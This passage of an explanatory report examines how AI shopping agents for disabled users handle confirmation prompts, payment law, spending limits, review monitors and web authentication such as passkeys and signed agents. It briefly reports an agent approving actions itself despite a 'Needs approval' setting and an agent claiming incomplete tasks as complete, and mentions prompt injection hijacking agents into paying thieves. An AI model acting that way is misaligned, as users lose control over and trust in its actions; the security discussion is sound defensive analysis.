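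One way for a website to meet the timing rule is to warn the user before time runs out and give her at least 20 seconds to extend the limit with a simple action, such as pressing the space bar. She must be able to do this at least ten times. The rule exempts real-time events, such as auctions, and time limits that are essential to the activity. A bank could reasonably argue that the time limit on a one-time code is essential.

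Safety checks can be part of accessibility. WCAG's error-prevention rule requires websites to protect people from expensive mistakes, because some disabled people are more likely to make them and less likely to notice. A shop can comply by letting the customer review and correct her order before she pays, as a good confirmation prompt does. It can also make the order reversible, so that it does not have to interrupt her.

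If an agent's maker followed these rules, the prompt would at least reach the user. The status-message rule would stop an approval request from appearing silently in a chat while a blind person waited for the agent to finish. A remote browser shown on her phone only as video would probably fail several WCAG rules. But a prompt that read only "Place the order?" could comply fully with WCAG and still give her no way to notice the six boxes of eggs.

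### When payment security requires a check

European payment law requires many of the steps that assistive agents hand over to their users. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, banks must apply strong customer authentication to most online payments. The customer has to provide two of three independent kinds of proof: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint.

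For an online payment, the bank must also show her the amount and the recipient and link her approval to both, so a thief who captures the approval cannot use it to pay somebody else. This resembles a good confirmation prompt, except that the information comes from the bank rather than from an agent that may have made a mistake. The bank doesn't show what is in the basket, though, so she could approve the correct total without noticing that the agent had chosen the wrong milk.

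The payment rules can conflict with the need for more time. A bank must log a customer out of her online account after no more than five minutes of inactivity. A switch user who stops to rest his hand could lose his place and have to log in again. The bank can argue that WCAG allows the limit because it is essential for security, but that would not help him.

The law does not force banks to choose a method that a customer can't use, and the European Accessibility Act requires the method they choose to be accessible. Together, the two laws point towards offering a choice of strong methods rather than a weaker check for disabled people. The Commission's 2023 proposal for a new payments regulation would make this more explicit by requiring banks to offer a method suited to each customer's situation and not to rely on smartphones alone.

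Some exceptions in European law could also reduce the number of checks. Banks may skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, within limits on either the number of consecutive payments or their total value. They may also let a customer add a shop to a list of trusted recipients, with one full check when she adds it. For a weekly supermarket order, this is a form of standing permission. However, banks do not have to offer it, and it does not limit what the agent buys from the shop.

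### Who pays when the agent is wrong

If the agent orders six boxes of eggs and the shopper approves the payment without noticing the quantity, she has probably made a binding contract. US federal law and the laws of every state except New York specifically recognise contracts made through "electronic agents", programs that can act without a person reviewing each step. The uniform state law lets customers undo some mistakes they make on a company's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. It has no equivalent rule for mistakes by the customer's own agent.

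In Europe, consumers can usually return online purchases such as a jumper within 14 days, but not food that spoils quickly, such as eggs. The law also requires a shop to make the customer explicitly acknowledge that she has to pay, usually by labelling the order button clearly. It is not settled whether a click by her agent counts as her acknowledgement.

The bank is unlikely to refund her for the eggs either, because she authorised a payment to the supermarket and the supermarket received it. Bank refunds mainly cover payments that people did not authorise, so she would have a better claim if a prompt injection led the agent to send money to a thief without her approval.

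In that case, European law generally requires the bank to refund her. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone misused a lost or stolen card or login, and all of it if she was grossly negligent. If the bank did not require strong authentication, she pays nothing unless she acted fraudulently. A bank that drops a check therefore takes on more of the risk. But if a customer gives her agent both her password and her one-time codes, the bank may argue that she was grossly negligent, even if she could not type the codes in time herself.

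American law fits agents less well. For bank transfers and debit cards, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without her authority and she receives no benefit from it. A payment started by a thief's attack through the agent could qualify, but a purchase the agent made by mistake might not, because no other person started it and she did receive the eggs. The Ninth Circuit's view that the agent is the user's tool would not help her, although the judges limited that view to the hacking laws.

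She might instead seek compensation from the agent's maker. Google's terms make users responsible for what its agent buys, and a few dollars' worth of eggs would not justify a lawsuit. But the EU's new Product Liability Directive could help if an agent's mistake caused an injury. It covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective agent ordered almond milk for someone with an almond allergy and she became ill, she could claim compensation from the maker without proving that it had been careless. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as the price of unwanted eggs.

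## Confirmation prompts that disabled users can use

Accessibility rules can ensure that a blind shopper hears a confirmation prompt, but they can't ensure that it mentions the six boxes of eggs in her order. Supporters of the fourth view, that each check should be redesigned, think prompts written for someone watching a screen cause much of the conflict between safety and access. With clearer prompts, a blind shopper could catch more mistakes, and the agent could ask her less often.

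### What developers assume about users

Hu, Yan and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *Position* (2026). They collected 778 tasks from 417 publications on helping blind and visually impaired people, and concluded that more capable models alone will not make agents reliable for this group. They say developers assume that users can quickly check an agent's work, that mistakes will be visible and easy to correct, and that the user and the agent see the same things, but none of these assumptions holds for the blind woman's grocery order.

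They argue that one result is that agents ask questions at the wrong times. An agent may book a ride to an unverified address without asking, yet request clarification about something trivial.

Hu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but Peng and colleagues did when they tested their pausing agent, Morae. Half of their 256 tasks required the agent to ask the user a question. OpenAI's Operator made only 59.1% of the necessary pauses, and 58.7% of the pauses it did make came when a question was needed. Morae made 69.8% of the necessary pauses, but about two in five of its pauses were still unnecessary or too early. Newer agents probably do better.

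Hu and colleagues want developers to settle several things before releasing an agent. One is an "interaction contract", which sets out how the agent communicates without a screen, including how much it says at once, when it must ask for confirmation and how the user corrects it. Another is a risk policy, which links signs of uncertainty to cautious responses. For example, if a medicine label is blurred or two readings of the dose conflict, the agent asks for another photo or refers the user to a pharmacist. They also want adjustable autonomy, which means the agent does more or less by itself depending on the risk, its confidence and the user's situation, and the user can overrule it. A shopping agent might choose a brand of flour without asking but check before replacing oat milk with something else.

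Nobody has yet tested this framework in use. Only 100 of the 778 tasks involve operating websites, email, documents and apps, and all of them concern people with visual impairments. Researchers have tested some parts of the framework separately, though rarely with disabled people.

### Asking only about consequential actions

The simplest way to reduce the burden is to stop asking about harmless steps. *Magentic-UI* (2025) gives its agent a written rule requiring approval for any action that is irreversible or could do harm, such as submitting a form, sending an email or buying something. The agent doesn't need approval to move between fields or run an ordinary search, and if it is unsure, it asks. Under this rule, a grocery order with 30 actions might need only one prompt.

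The agent still has to recognise which actions are consequential. A button labelled "Continue" may place an order, and a prompt injection could cause the agent to treat a payment as routine. A fixed rule in ordinary software could therefore require confirmation for payments to new recipients, like Chrome's rule for banking sites.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends pausing before the first consequential change and showing its exact effect and the remaining alternatives. For a grocery order, this could be a single summary before payment. A switch user would then answer one question instead of several.

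A confirmation prompt at the end of a task can come too late. Seven of the eight people in the early round of research by Zhou and colleagues disliked agents that asked for confirmation only when they had finished. One described a result so far from what they wanted that the whole run was a waste. Asking earlier can take longer, though. The blind and low-vision people who tested Morae made choices that suited them better, but they took an average of 129 seconds per task, compared with 87 seconds with Operator.

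An agent can ask for confirmation during a task or present one summary at the end, and the better choice depends on whether later steps build on earlier ones. One summary is enough for a grocery order, because choosing the wrong eggs does not affect the bread. An agent booking a trip should ask about the train before it reserves a hotel, because a mistake about the train could put the hotel booking on the wrong night.

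### A payment prompt in two versions

Suppose the grocery agent has filled the basket and reached the payment step. A poor prompt might read:

> I've finished your shopping and everything looks good. The total is £58.40. Shall I go ahead?

An improved version might read:

> Pay Ashby Grocers £58.40? You have not paid yet. Two things differ from your list. The basket has 6 boxes of eggs, 36 eggs in all, but you asked for "six eggs". It has almond milk because the oat milk you asked for is out of stock. The other 19 items match. Delivery is on Thursday, 6 to 7 pm. You can cancel free of charge until 10 pm on Wednesday. You can choose pay, change, read all or stop.

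The improved prompt opens with the action, the recipient and the amount, so she knows immediately that the question is about money, whereas "Shall I go ahead?" could refer to anything. She learns from the second sentence that the order has not gone through yet, which she can't check by glancing at the page. The prompt no longer includes the agent's opinion that "everything looks good", because it gives her no information and encourages her to say yes.

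The prompt lists the differences first, so she doesn't have to listen to 19 correct items before she hears about the eggs. It repeats her words because she may not remember exactly what she asked for. It also gives the number of eggs, since "6 boxes" is easy to mishear as "six". It includes the delivery time so she can check that she will be at home, and the cancellation deadline so she knows how long she has to correct a mistake.

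"Change" lets her correct the eggs without starting again, and "read all" lets her check the whole basket. "Stop" is clearer than "cancel", which could mean closing the prompt or cancelling the whole order.

### Where the prompt gets its facts

A better-worded summary helps little if the agent writes it from memory and repeats its own mistake. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by filling in the prompt from a separate record of what the agent did, rather than the agent's own account. The prompt quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact action that will follow. If the details change after the user approves, the software checks again.

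For the grocery order, ordinary software could fill in the confirmation prompt by copying the items, quantities and price from the shop's basket and the user's request from a saved transcript. If the agent had mistakenly added six boxes of eggs instead of six eggs, the prompt would show six boxes.

This does not remove every error. Software can copy "6 boxes" reliably, but deciding whether that matches "six eggs" takes some judgement, and a language model could wrongly count the eggs among the 19 matching items. The prompt therefore needs the "read all" option. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a confident but wrong summary, but have not tested one. They also found that summarising the consequence made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the summary and the same number with a full log.

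### Speech and braille

For a screen reader user, the prompt also has to be easy to notice and find again. Morae plays a distinctive tone when it needs an answer. *Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes a chat page that its designers tested with a blind co-author. The page announces when the AI is thinking and reads out each answer as it arrives. It gives every message a heading and labels it "You said" or "Assistant said", so the user can jump between messages. With the same features, a shopper who missed the price could return to the prompt without listening to the whole conversation.

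Deafblind users would miss the tone, so their phone or braille display should vibrate instead. Long prompts are a particular problem for them. *Supporting Multimodal Data Interaction on Refreshable Tactile Displays* (2026), which concerns charts for blind people, notes that chatbot answers do not fit easily in braille on a tactile display. Many braille displays show 40 characters or fewer at a time, so the improved prompt would take at least nine lines. A braille version could give one fact per line:

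> Pay Ashby £58.40? 2 changes.
>
> Eggs: 36. You asked for 6.
>
> Milk: almond. You asked for oat.
>
> Pay, change, read all or stop?

The delivery time and the cancellation deadline could move to "read all". This version should stay on the display until the user answers, because she may need to read and reply with the same hand.

### Switches, voice and cognitive disabilities

For switch users, the number of options matters as much as the wording. *It's Complicated* (2026), on communication devices that use AI, notes that some switch systems need several presses for a single selection, and that in one of them, Nomon, offering more options can increase the number of presses. Correcting errors can also take up most of a user's time. A switch version of the payment prompt could therefore start with only "pay", "change" and "stop", and offer "read all" under "change". The highlight should start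 on "stop", so that an accidental early press does not spend money.

Answering by voice is quick for many people with limited movement, but it doesn't work for everyone. In *AdaptType* (2026), a study of text entry for people with upper-body impairments, voice input worked well overall but was less effective for correcting errors than for dictation. One participant mentioned losing their voice. Users therefore need a second way to answer spoken prompts.

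Voice systems can also mishear a reply. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) describes a prototype with three levels of confirmation and adjustable confidence thresholds. Adjustable thresholds could help people whose speech is unclear, because a system set for typical speech might make them repeat every answer. The designers have not yet tested the prototype with children.

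There is much less evidence about people with cognitive disabilities. Peng and colleagues suggested simpler text for them but did not test it. For someone who loses track easily, the agent could ask about the eggs, then the milk, then the payment, and remind them each time that this is the weekly food order. It could show a picture of six egg boxes, and it should use the same words for the same choices every week.

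Splitting the prompt means answering three questions instead of one, which would not be worth the extra effort for a switch user whose hand tires. Users should therefore be able to choose a format without telling the company what disability they have.

### No time limit

People who use speech devices often feel rushed. One participant in *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency* (2026) said, "People try to rush me, that makes me struggle." A confirmation prompt that disappears after ten seconds puts the same pressure on them.

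*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause if the user doesn't respond, and that the prompt explain this. Pausing is the safe default for a payment because the agent never treats silence as consent. The guide also recommends green, yellow and red signals for risk, which would be useless to a blind person unless the prompt also gave the risk in words.

While a user composes an answer, however, the delivery slot may go to someone else or the website may log the agent out. The agent can save the shopping list and check the basket again once the user answers. If nothing has changed, it can pay without asking again. The user could also agree in advance to small changes, such as a price up to £2 higher, so that a slow answer doesn't lead to a second prompt.

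### Undo periods

An agent can also let the user stop or reverse an action afterwards instead of asking for confirmation beforehand. Gmail, for example, can hold a sent message for up to 30 seconds so the sender can cancel it. An agent could similarly hold a grocery order for an hour. Once the order has reached the shop, undoing it means cancelling it and getting a refund.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) distinguishes actions that software can reverse exactly from those that somebody can compensate for, those that are difficult to recover from, and those that are irreversible. A deleted calendar entry may come back exactly as it was. A refund compensates a shopper for a cancelled order, but she may have lost her delivery slot. Once someone has read an email, the sender can't undo that. The paper therefore concludes that having an undo command isn't enough reason to let an agent act alone. The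 agent also needs a record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, and a tested way of doing so that doesn't destroy later work.

*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 included any way to roll back what an agent had done. Even fewer included a way to reverse outside effects, such as payments.

A disabled user may also need longer to undo something. A switch user takes about thirty seconds to spell "yes" by scanning. The time limit for undoing an action should start when the user hears what happened, and one command to the agent should be enough to undo it, because a shop's cancellation page may be as hard to use as its checkout.

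An undo period also depends on the user learning that something went wrong. In the week-long field study by Peng and colleagues, the agent reported 484 tasks as complete, but 295 of them were not, either because it had made a mistake or because it had never asked for a necessary detail. An undo period is therefore safest when the user learns what happened from the shop's own confirmation. It would probably let the shopper cancel an order for 36 eggs, but it is a poor substitute for asking about an allergen.

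### Standing permission with a spending limit

The grocery shopper could give her agent standing permission to order from one shop, up to £70 a week, for three months, with no substitutes. The agent would not have to ask before each payment as long as it stayed within these limits.

If the limit were £70 per order, a faulty or hijacked agent could place ten orders and spend £700. A £70 weekly limit would cap the loss at £70 a week until she noticed. The ban on substitutes would stop the almond milk, which costs too little for a spending limit to catch. Neither rule would stop the six boxes of eggs. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described the same weakness in agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required.

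In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 products and found that each "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and nothing later narrows it. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had created their own rules for approving commands automatically, and many of these rules allowed nearly anything. A user who needs ten seconds for every answer has an even stronger reason to choose "always allow". The prompt should therefore make a narrow permission, such as "this shop, up to £70 a week", as easy to choose as "always allow".

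Withdrawing a permission can be harder than giving it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, only six of which clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had no setting for withdrawing access to a folder. The Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user, even when the user had chosen "Needs approval". A sighted user might notice an email draft created this way on the screen, but a blind user could easily miss it.

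The agent also shouldn't be able to change the spending limit. A bank could enforce it, or a shop could check a signed payment authorisation. A prepaid card with £70 on it has much the same effect today, if the user can top it up without help.

### A second program that checks the agent's work

A separate program can compare the basket with the shopping list before the order goes through. Some checks need only arithmetic, such as comparing the total with the weekly limit. The program can also check the order against what the shopper has said about herself. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of disabled people who use chatbots, found that the most common failure was recommending something the user had already said they could not do. It proposes checking each recommendation against such statements. If the shopper had mentioned her almond allergy once, this check could keep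 the almond milk out of every weekly order without asking her anything.

In the test that Anthropic commissioned, the automatic reviewer blocked 800 dangerous commands that human testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the reviewer had let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Hossain and colleagues tested their own monitor with two small models under attack. With one of the models, the monitor cut the runs in which the agent carried out a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120, but it also cut the legitimate tasks completed from 104 to 100 out of 120.

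Their monitor normally caught 86.2% of violations that built up over several steps, but only 37.5% when it wasn't given the user's own restrictions. A program that checks only for general signs of danger would probably not flag almond milk, even if the user had forbidden it.

Fewer prompts may give attackers more room to deceive the user, and Wang and colleagues add that an attack that deceives the agent may also deceive a second model that reviews it. But Anthropic's figures suggest that requiring people to approve everything is a weak defence. Among real programming sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. In outside tests of three Claude models with the reviewer on, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded.

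These are a company's figures for its own product, and the people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. A hijacked shopping agent could also do something that looks ordinary, such as buying the right jumper from a fraudulent seller. The evidence supports removing prompts about routine clicks, but not removing the prompt before a payment to a new recipient. The user is more likely to consider that prompt carefully if it is the only one she gets that day.

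### Approval by a trusted person

Some users may want another person to look at a purchase before it goes through. For example, a man with a learning disability might ask his brother to look at any payment over £100 to a company he hasn't used before. The agent would send the brother the same short summary and wait for his reply.

Hu and colleagues propose that agents refer difficult cases to a human helper, but they do not explain how the user would choose that person or limit their role. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement with AI agents, so the case for it is based on reasoning and on experience with human support.

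The brother could give advice and leave the decision to the user, or the payment could require both of them to agree. Advice is closer to what the UN committee describes as supported decision-making. A veto gives more protection against scams but lets the brother block a purchase merely because he disapproves of it. The veto should apply only if the user has asked for it, and the user should be able to end it himself.

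If a disabled user relies on his brother to confirm purchases, the brother may steal from him. The agent's maker can limit the damage by restricting what the brother can do. The brother should not be able to start a payment, raise a limit or change the delivery address. He should see the purchase he is asked to confirm but not the rest of the account, and the user should be able to keep some purchases private, such as those from a pharmacy. The user also needs a record of his brother's replies in a form the user can read, and a way to remove his brother without his brother's help.

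These limits work better against theft than against pressure. A controlling relative can stand beside the user and tell him what to approve, and no wording of the prompt will prevent that. A day's delay on large payments to new recipients would at least give the user time to speak to someone else.

Not giving carers a comment-only role is also risky, because users who can't complete a purchase alone may share their passwords instead. A carer who has the password has far more opportunity to steal than one who can only comment on a purchase.

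## Proving to a website that a person stands behind the agent

The supermarket can't tell that the shopper has checked her order, however carefully she did it. Its website receives requests from a program, and they contain no evidence that a customer heard the summary, corrected the eggs and agreed to pay. The bot block may have trouble distinguishing her agent from a program that is trying out stolen passwords.

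Websites usually try to tell wanted visitors from unwanted ones by checking whether the visitor is human. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that this is the wrong question, because websites want some bots and don't want some humans. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in how websites answer, but the grocery order supports its argument. A check that admits only humans would let in a thief who types a stolen card number by hand and turn away the blind customer's agent.

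Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, argues that bots do harm because they work at a scale no person could match. A website can therefore tolerate a program if it knows that whoever sent it can make only a limited number of requests. If the supermarket allows each visitor ten login attempts a day, an attacker needs 100,000 separate identities to try a million stolen passwords in a day. The shopper, who needs to log in only once a week, stays well within the limit.

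It is usually more useful for a website to check whether someone is accountable for a request, and within what limits, than whether the visitor is human. Someone is accountable if they have something to lose when the request is abusive, such as an account, a paid subscription or the money being spent. The limits can cover the number of requests, the kinds of action or the amount of money. A page of opening hours needs only a limit on requests, whereas a payment needs proof of what the customer authorised. Being human still matters when each person should get only one of something, such as a vote in an online poll, but it doesn't matter for buying groceries.

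Five technologies can provide part of the proof that a person stands behind an agent. How well each serves disabled people depends on whether a blind, deafblind or motor-impaired person can enrol, whether the proof works when an agent is acting, whether it reveals a disability, and what happens to people without the necessary device or document. Researchers have published very little about enrolment by disabled people, so most judgements about it have to be based on the steps each system requires.

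### Passkeys

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. When the shopper creates a passkey for the supermarket's website, her phone or password manager keeps the private key and gives the website the public key. At each login, the website sends a new random number. She unlocks the passkey with her fingerprint, face or PIN, her phone or password manager signs the number with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

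The proof comes from her own phone, and the supermarket learns only that someone who can unlock it wants to use the account. Her fingerprint never leaves the phone. Passkeys are by far the most widely used of these technologies. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group that develops them, reports that there are now five billion.

Passkeys help protect blind people from fake websites that try to steal their logins. A passkey works only on the website it was created for, so a fake supermarket site can't get a blind shopper's login with it, even if she doesn't notice the wrong address when her screen reader speaks it.

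Most disabled people who can already unlock their phones can probably enrol. A deafblind person can enter a PIN on a braille keyboard, and a switch user does not have to enter a code before it expires. The main difficulty is that a screen reader that works only in the browser may be unable to read the message asking the user to unlock the passkey, as *Broken Access* found with security keys. The passkey itself reveals nothing about a disability. Someone without a suitable device has to use passwords and codes instead.

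An agent on the shopper's own computer can open the login page and wait while she unlocks the passkey. Passkeys are harder to use with ChatGPT's cloud browser. To prevent phishing, the phone that holds the passkey normally has to be close to the computer that is logging in, and OpenAI's computer may be on another continent.

After the login, the supermarket still can't distinguish her clicks from the agent's. The FIDO Alliance says existing login systems assume people will use websites directly, so users may share their passwords with agents. In April it set up a working group, chaired by people from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, to develop ways for users to give an agent limited authority without sharing their login. A passkey also does little against fake accounts, because a fraudster can create a new passkey for each one.

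### Anonymous tokens

An anonymous token lets a website check that someone has already vouched for a visitor, but doesn't reveal the visitor's identity. The main system, Privacy Pass, dates from 2018 and originally spared users of Tor, a browser that hides their location, from repeated Cloudflare CAPTCHAs.

An issuer first checks the visitor, perhaps with a CAPTCHA. The visitor's browser then generates some random numbers and disguises them mathematically. The issuer signs the disguised numbers, and the browser removes the disguise, which leaves valid signatures on numbers the issuer has never seen. Each signed number is a token that the browser can later present to another website. That website can verify the signature, but it can't tell from the token which visitor it was issued to, even if it compares records with the issuer.

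Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mostly for services that hide people's internet addresses. If the issuer's check is a CAPTCHA, a blind person who passes it can use the tokens to skip many later tests, but a deafblind person who cannot pass it gets no tokens.

Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, avoid the test. Apple confirms that the device is genuine, and the device obtains and uses tokens in the background. Someone who already owns an Apple device can therefore enrol without having to see, hear or press anything. The tokens don't reveal a disability, and an agent working in Safari on the user's own Mac could use them. But a blind person with a second-hand Windows laptop and a free screen reader gets no tokens, and neither does a browser running on OpenAI's computers.

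Privacy Pass also has trouble with visitors who behave well at first. If an issuer has given someone 100 tokens and she starts to abuse a website after using two, nobody can cancel just her other 98.

A newer design, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), is meant to fix this. Cloudflare announced it on 22 June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the shopping platform Shopify. Mozilla says any organisation that knows its users could vouch for them, provided it offers something hard to obtain in bulk, such as a subscription or a verified phone number.

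Suppose the shopper subscribes to a newspaper, which gives her browser an endorsement. When she first visits the supermarket's website, the browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential from whoever manages the supermarket's limits, which may be the supermarket itself. The credential contains a hidden counter, which might start at 50 requests. The supermarket can raise the counter if she behaves well and lower it if she doesn't, but it learns only whether she is within her limit.

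The design lets her agent carry her credential. She is then accountable for what the agent does, and the supermarket need not give it more access than it would give her. Alternatively, the company that runs the agent can vouch for it.

PACT could also spare disabled people from having to join a visible register, a problem that has held back special arrangements for them. A charity for blind people could vouch for its members, and the supermarket would learn only that one of the organisations it trusts had done so, not which one. But the supermarket must give every newcomer the same starting limit, since a different limit would reveal who had vouched for her. In practice, the weakest organisation on the list determines that limit, which gives the supermarket a reason to leave off a small charity it knows little about. Mozilla proposes encrypted statistics that would show how much abuse came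 through each organisation, so that a small one could earn trust on its record.

People without an endorsement would still have to solve a CAPTCHA, open an account or log in. PACT was not yet available at the end of July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026). That month, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) published a first technical draft of the underlying system, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*.

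### Signed agents

An agent's signature identifies the service behind it rather than the user. The leading method is Web Bot Auth. The agent's maker publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the private key. Each of the agent's requests carries a signature and that address, so the website can fetch the public key and check that the request came from, for example, ChatGPT.

When companies sign their agents' requests, the user does nothing, so enrolment is equally easy for everyone. This option also works best with a remote browser, and companies already use it. Cloudflare lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and itself among those that sign requests, and CHEQ, a security company, reports that Shopify joined them in May.

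However, the current draft of the standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), states that the signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The draft does not cover proof about the human user. If an attacker takes over the shopper's agent through prompt injection, the agent's requests will still carry a valid signature.

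Any website that receives a signature from an agent made for blind people could infer that the user is probably blind, whereas a signature from ChatGPT does not reveal a disability. Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to individual people, since websites could use them for tracking, but avoiding such keys does not stop websites from inferring a disability from the product itself.

Signing makes honest agents easier to block, as would the disclosure that Amazon wanted from Perplexity. The signature helps the shopper only if the supermarket has decided to allow ChatGPT.

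*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a version that would prevent websites from singling out agents in this way. An outside organisation checks the agent's maker and vouches for it, and the website learns which organisation vouched but not which agent is visiting. The website can limit each agent's requests, but cannot keep a list of banned agents or examine what a particular one has done. Websites that worry about fraud may consider that too much to give up. An organisation that vouched only for assistive tools would also reveal that the visitor was using one, unless the system hid which of several organisations had vouched.

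### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who has not already enrolled under another name, without revealing who they are. A government or a company checks each applicant once, and the holder can then prove this to many websites. The best-known example is World ID, whose operators photograph people's irises with a device called the Orb. Few ordinary shops use these credentials yet. EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These wallets could eventually supply similar proofs, and EU law requires them to be accessible to disabled people.

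This option is weakest at enrolment. An iris scan excludes people with artificial eyes and may fail for people whose eyes move involuntarily. Someone who rarely leaves home may not be able to reach the scanner. Enrolling with an identity document and a selfie brings the problems those checks already cause. The stricter an issuer is about admitting each person only once, the fewer alternatives it can safely offer, so the credential may be hardest to get for the people most likely to need an agent.

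An issuer that offers alternatives to the scanner has to make all the credentials indistinguishable. If people who could not use the scanner received a different kind, it would reveal to every website that they probably had a disability.

A holder could let her agent present the credential, but this would show only that a person enrolled at some point, not that she had asked for 36 eggs. A personhood credential also requires more than a supermarket needs. Cloudflare's announcement of PACT also refers to websites with strong knowledge of "personhood", but Mozilla's design would accept a phone number or a subscription, which the shopper already has. Some people would have two, but that doesn't matter for rate limits.

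### Signed payment authorisations

The options so far help an agent get into the website, while a signed payment authorisation sets out what the agent may buy there. The most developed system for this is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which calls each signed authorisation a mandate. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that a Checkout Mandate covers what the customer wants to buy and a Payment Mandate covers how she wants to pay.

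Both mandates can start open, containing only limits. The shopper might authorise her weekly list from Ashby Grocers, for up to £70, on one card and with no substitutes. Her device signs these instructions after she unlocks it. The agent then fills the basket and the mandates close, meaning they now apply only to that exact basket and amount. If she is present, she approves the final version herself. If she isn't, the agent can complete the purchase within the limits she signed. The shop and the payment companies can check the closed mandates against the open ones.

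This would prevent the agent from quietly changing a standing permission. It might also catch the six boxes of eggs, if the signed list says "6 eggs" in a form that software can compare with the basket. If the agent wrote "6 boxes" in the list by mistake and the shopper signed it, the comparison would not catch the mistake. She needs to hear the contents before signing, as with any other confirmation prompt.

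In a dispute, a signed record can help or hurt a shopper who uses a screen reader. If she had forbidden substitutes and almond milk arrived in place of what she ordered, she could use the record to prove that it was not her fault. But if the screen on which she signed did not work with her screen reader, the shop would hold cryptographic proof that she had agreed to something she never heard.

People who can use a passkey could probably sign a mandate, since both involve unlocking a device. People without such a device would pay as they do now. A grocery list can reveal a disability, for example if it includes incontinence pads. Verifiable Intent, a companion system that Mastercard developed with Google, can show the shop and the bank different parts of the record, so the bank need not see the list.

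In April, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance and released a version that allows payments while the user is absent. A FIDO group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa is still turning it into a common standard, so the shopper can't yet expect her supermarket to accept it.

### The grocery order again

The table shows what each option could do about the stops in the grocery order if the supermarket and the bank chose to accept it.

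| Stop | Passkey | Anonymous token | Signed agent | Personhood credential | Payment authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT asks to visit the site | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Could go, if it names the shop |
| Bot block | Stays | Could go | Could go | Could go | Stays |
| Login and one-time code | Becomes one unlocking step | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| CAPTCHA | Stays | Could go | Could go | Could go | Stays |
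| Question before payment | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Could move to when she sets the limits |
| Bank's approval | Could become one unlocking step | Stays | Stays | Stays | Could go, if the bank may rely on it |

No single option handles every check, but three together come close. A signature or an anonymous token would get the agent past the bot block and the CAPTCHA, a passkey would handle the login, and a payment authorisation would cover the purchase. The shopper would unlock her phone once or twice and listen to one summary, but she would not have to take over the remote browser, the step where her screen reader was most likely to fail.

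The bank's approval is the hardest to remove, because European law generally requires the customer to approve a specific amount, and an instruction to spend "up to £70" doesn't give one. A bank might still accept the instruction under an existing exception, such as the list of trusted shops.

The signed agent is already available as a solution to the bot block. PACT would suit the shopper better in the long run because her access would not depend on whether the supermarket trusts ChatGPT. However, OpenAI would have to let its remote browser carry her credential.

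### Who decides whose proof counts

All of these systems need someone to decide which proofs to accept. Cloudflare writes that an anonymous system can hold people accountable only if someone sets and enforces rules, and that nothing in wide use yet does this for website visitors.

rud.is (2026), a technology blog, objects that the companies behind PACT announced the technology before settling who may issue tokens. Cloudflare already protects a large share of the web and also hosts AI agents, so it would gain from deciding which visitors are legitimate. The post compares PACT to Web Environment Integrity, a Google proposal that would have let websites demand proof of which browser and device a visitor was using. Google abandoned it in 2023 after protests that it would give a few companies a veto over the web. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* makes much the same complaint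 about Apple's tokens. Mozilla answers it in PACT by letting each website choose whom to trust.

That answer doesn't address the post's best argument, which is that tokens can end up excluding people without anyone planning it. Tokens begin as a convenience that lets some visitors skip a CAPTCHA. As more visitors carry them, a visitor without one starts to look suspicious, and each website reasonably makes its checks a little stricter, until people without tokens can hardly get in. The post lists accessibility tools among the software likely to end up in that position. Cloudflare concedes that a system for proving things can become a system for requiring proof, and says work should stop if approval by particular device makers becomes the only proof that counts.

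Signed agents face the same danger if websites accept only those on an approved list. A volunteer who maintains a free agent for switch users can publish a key as easily as OpenAI can, because Web Bot Auth requires only a web address. But a supermarket that has approved ten large services will not recognise the volunteer's signature. Meunier and Major state that a missing signature is no evidence against the sender, but they let each website decide how to treat unsigned visitors. Cloudflare has proposed an open registry format that would let any website look up agents' keys. This would make the volunteer's agent easier to find, but might not give websites more reason to trust it. The anonymous version could be worse, since Rescorla and Barnes suggest that an organisation might vouch only for registered companies or for applicants who pay $100.

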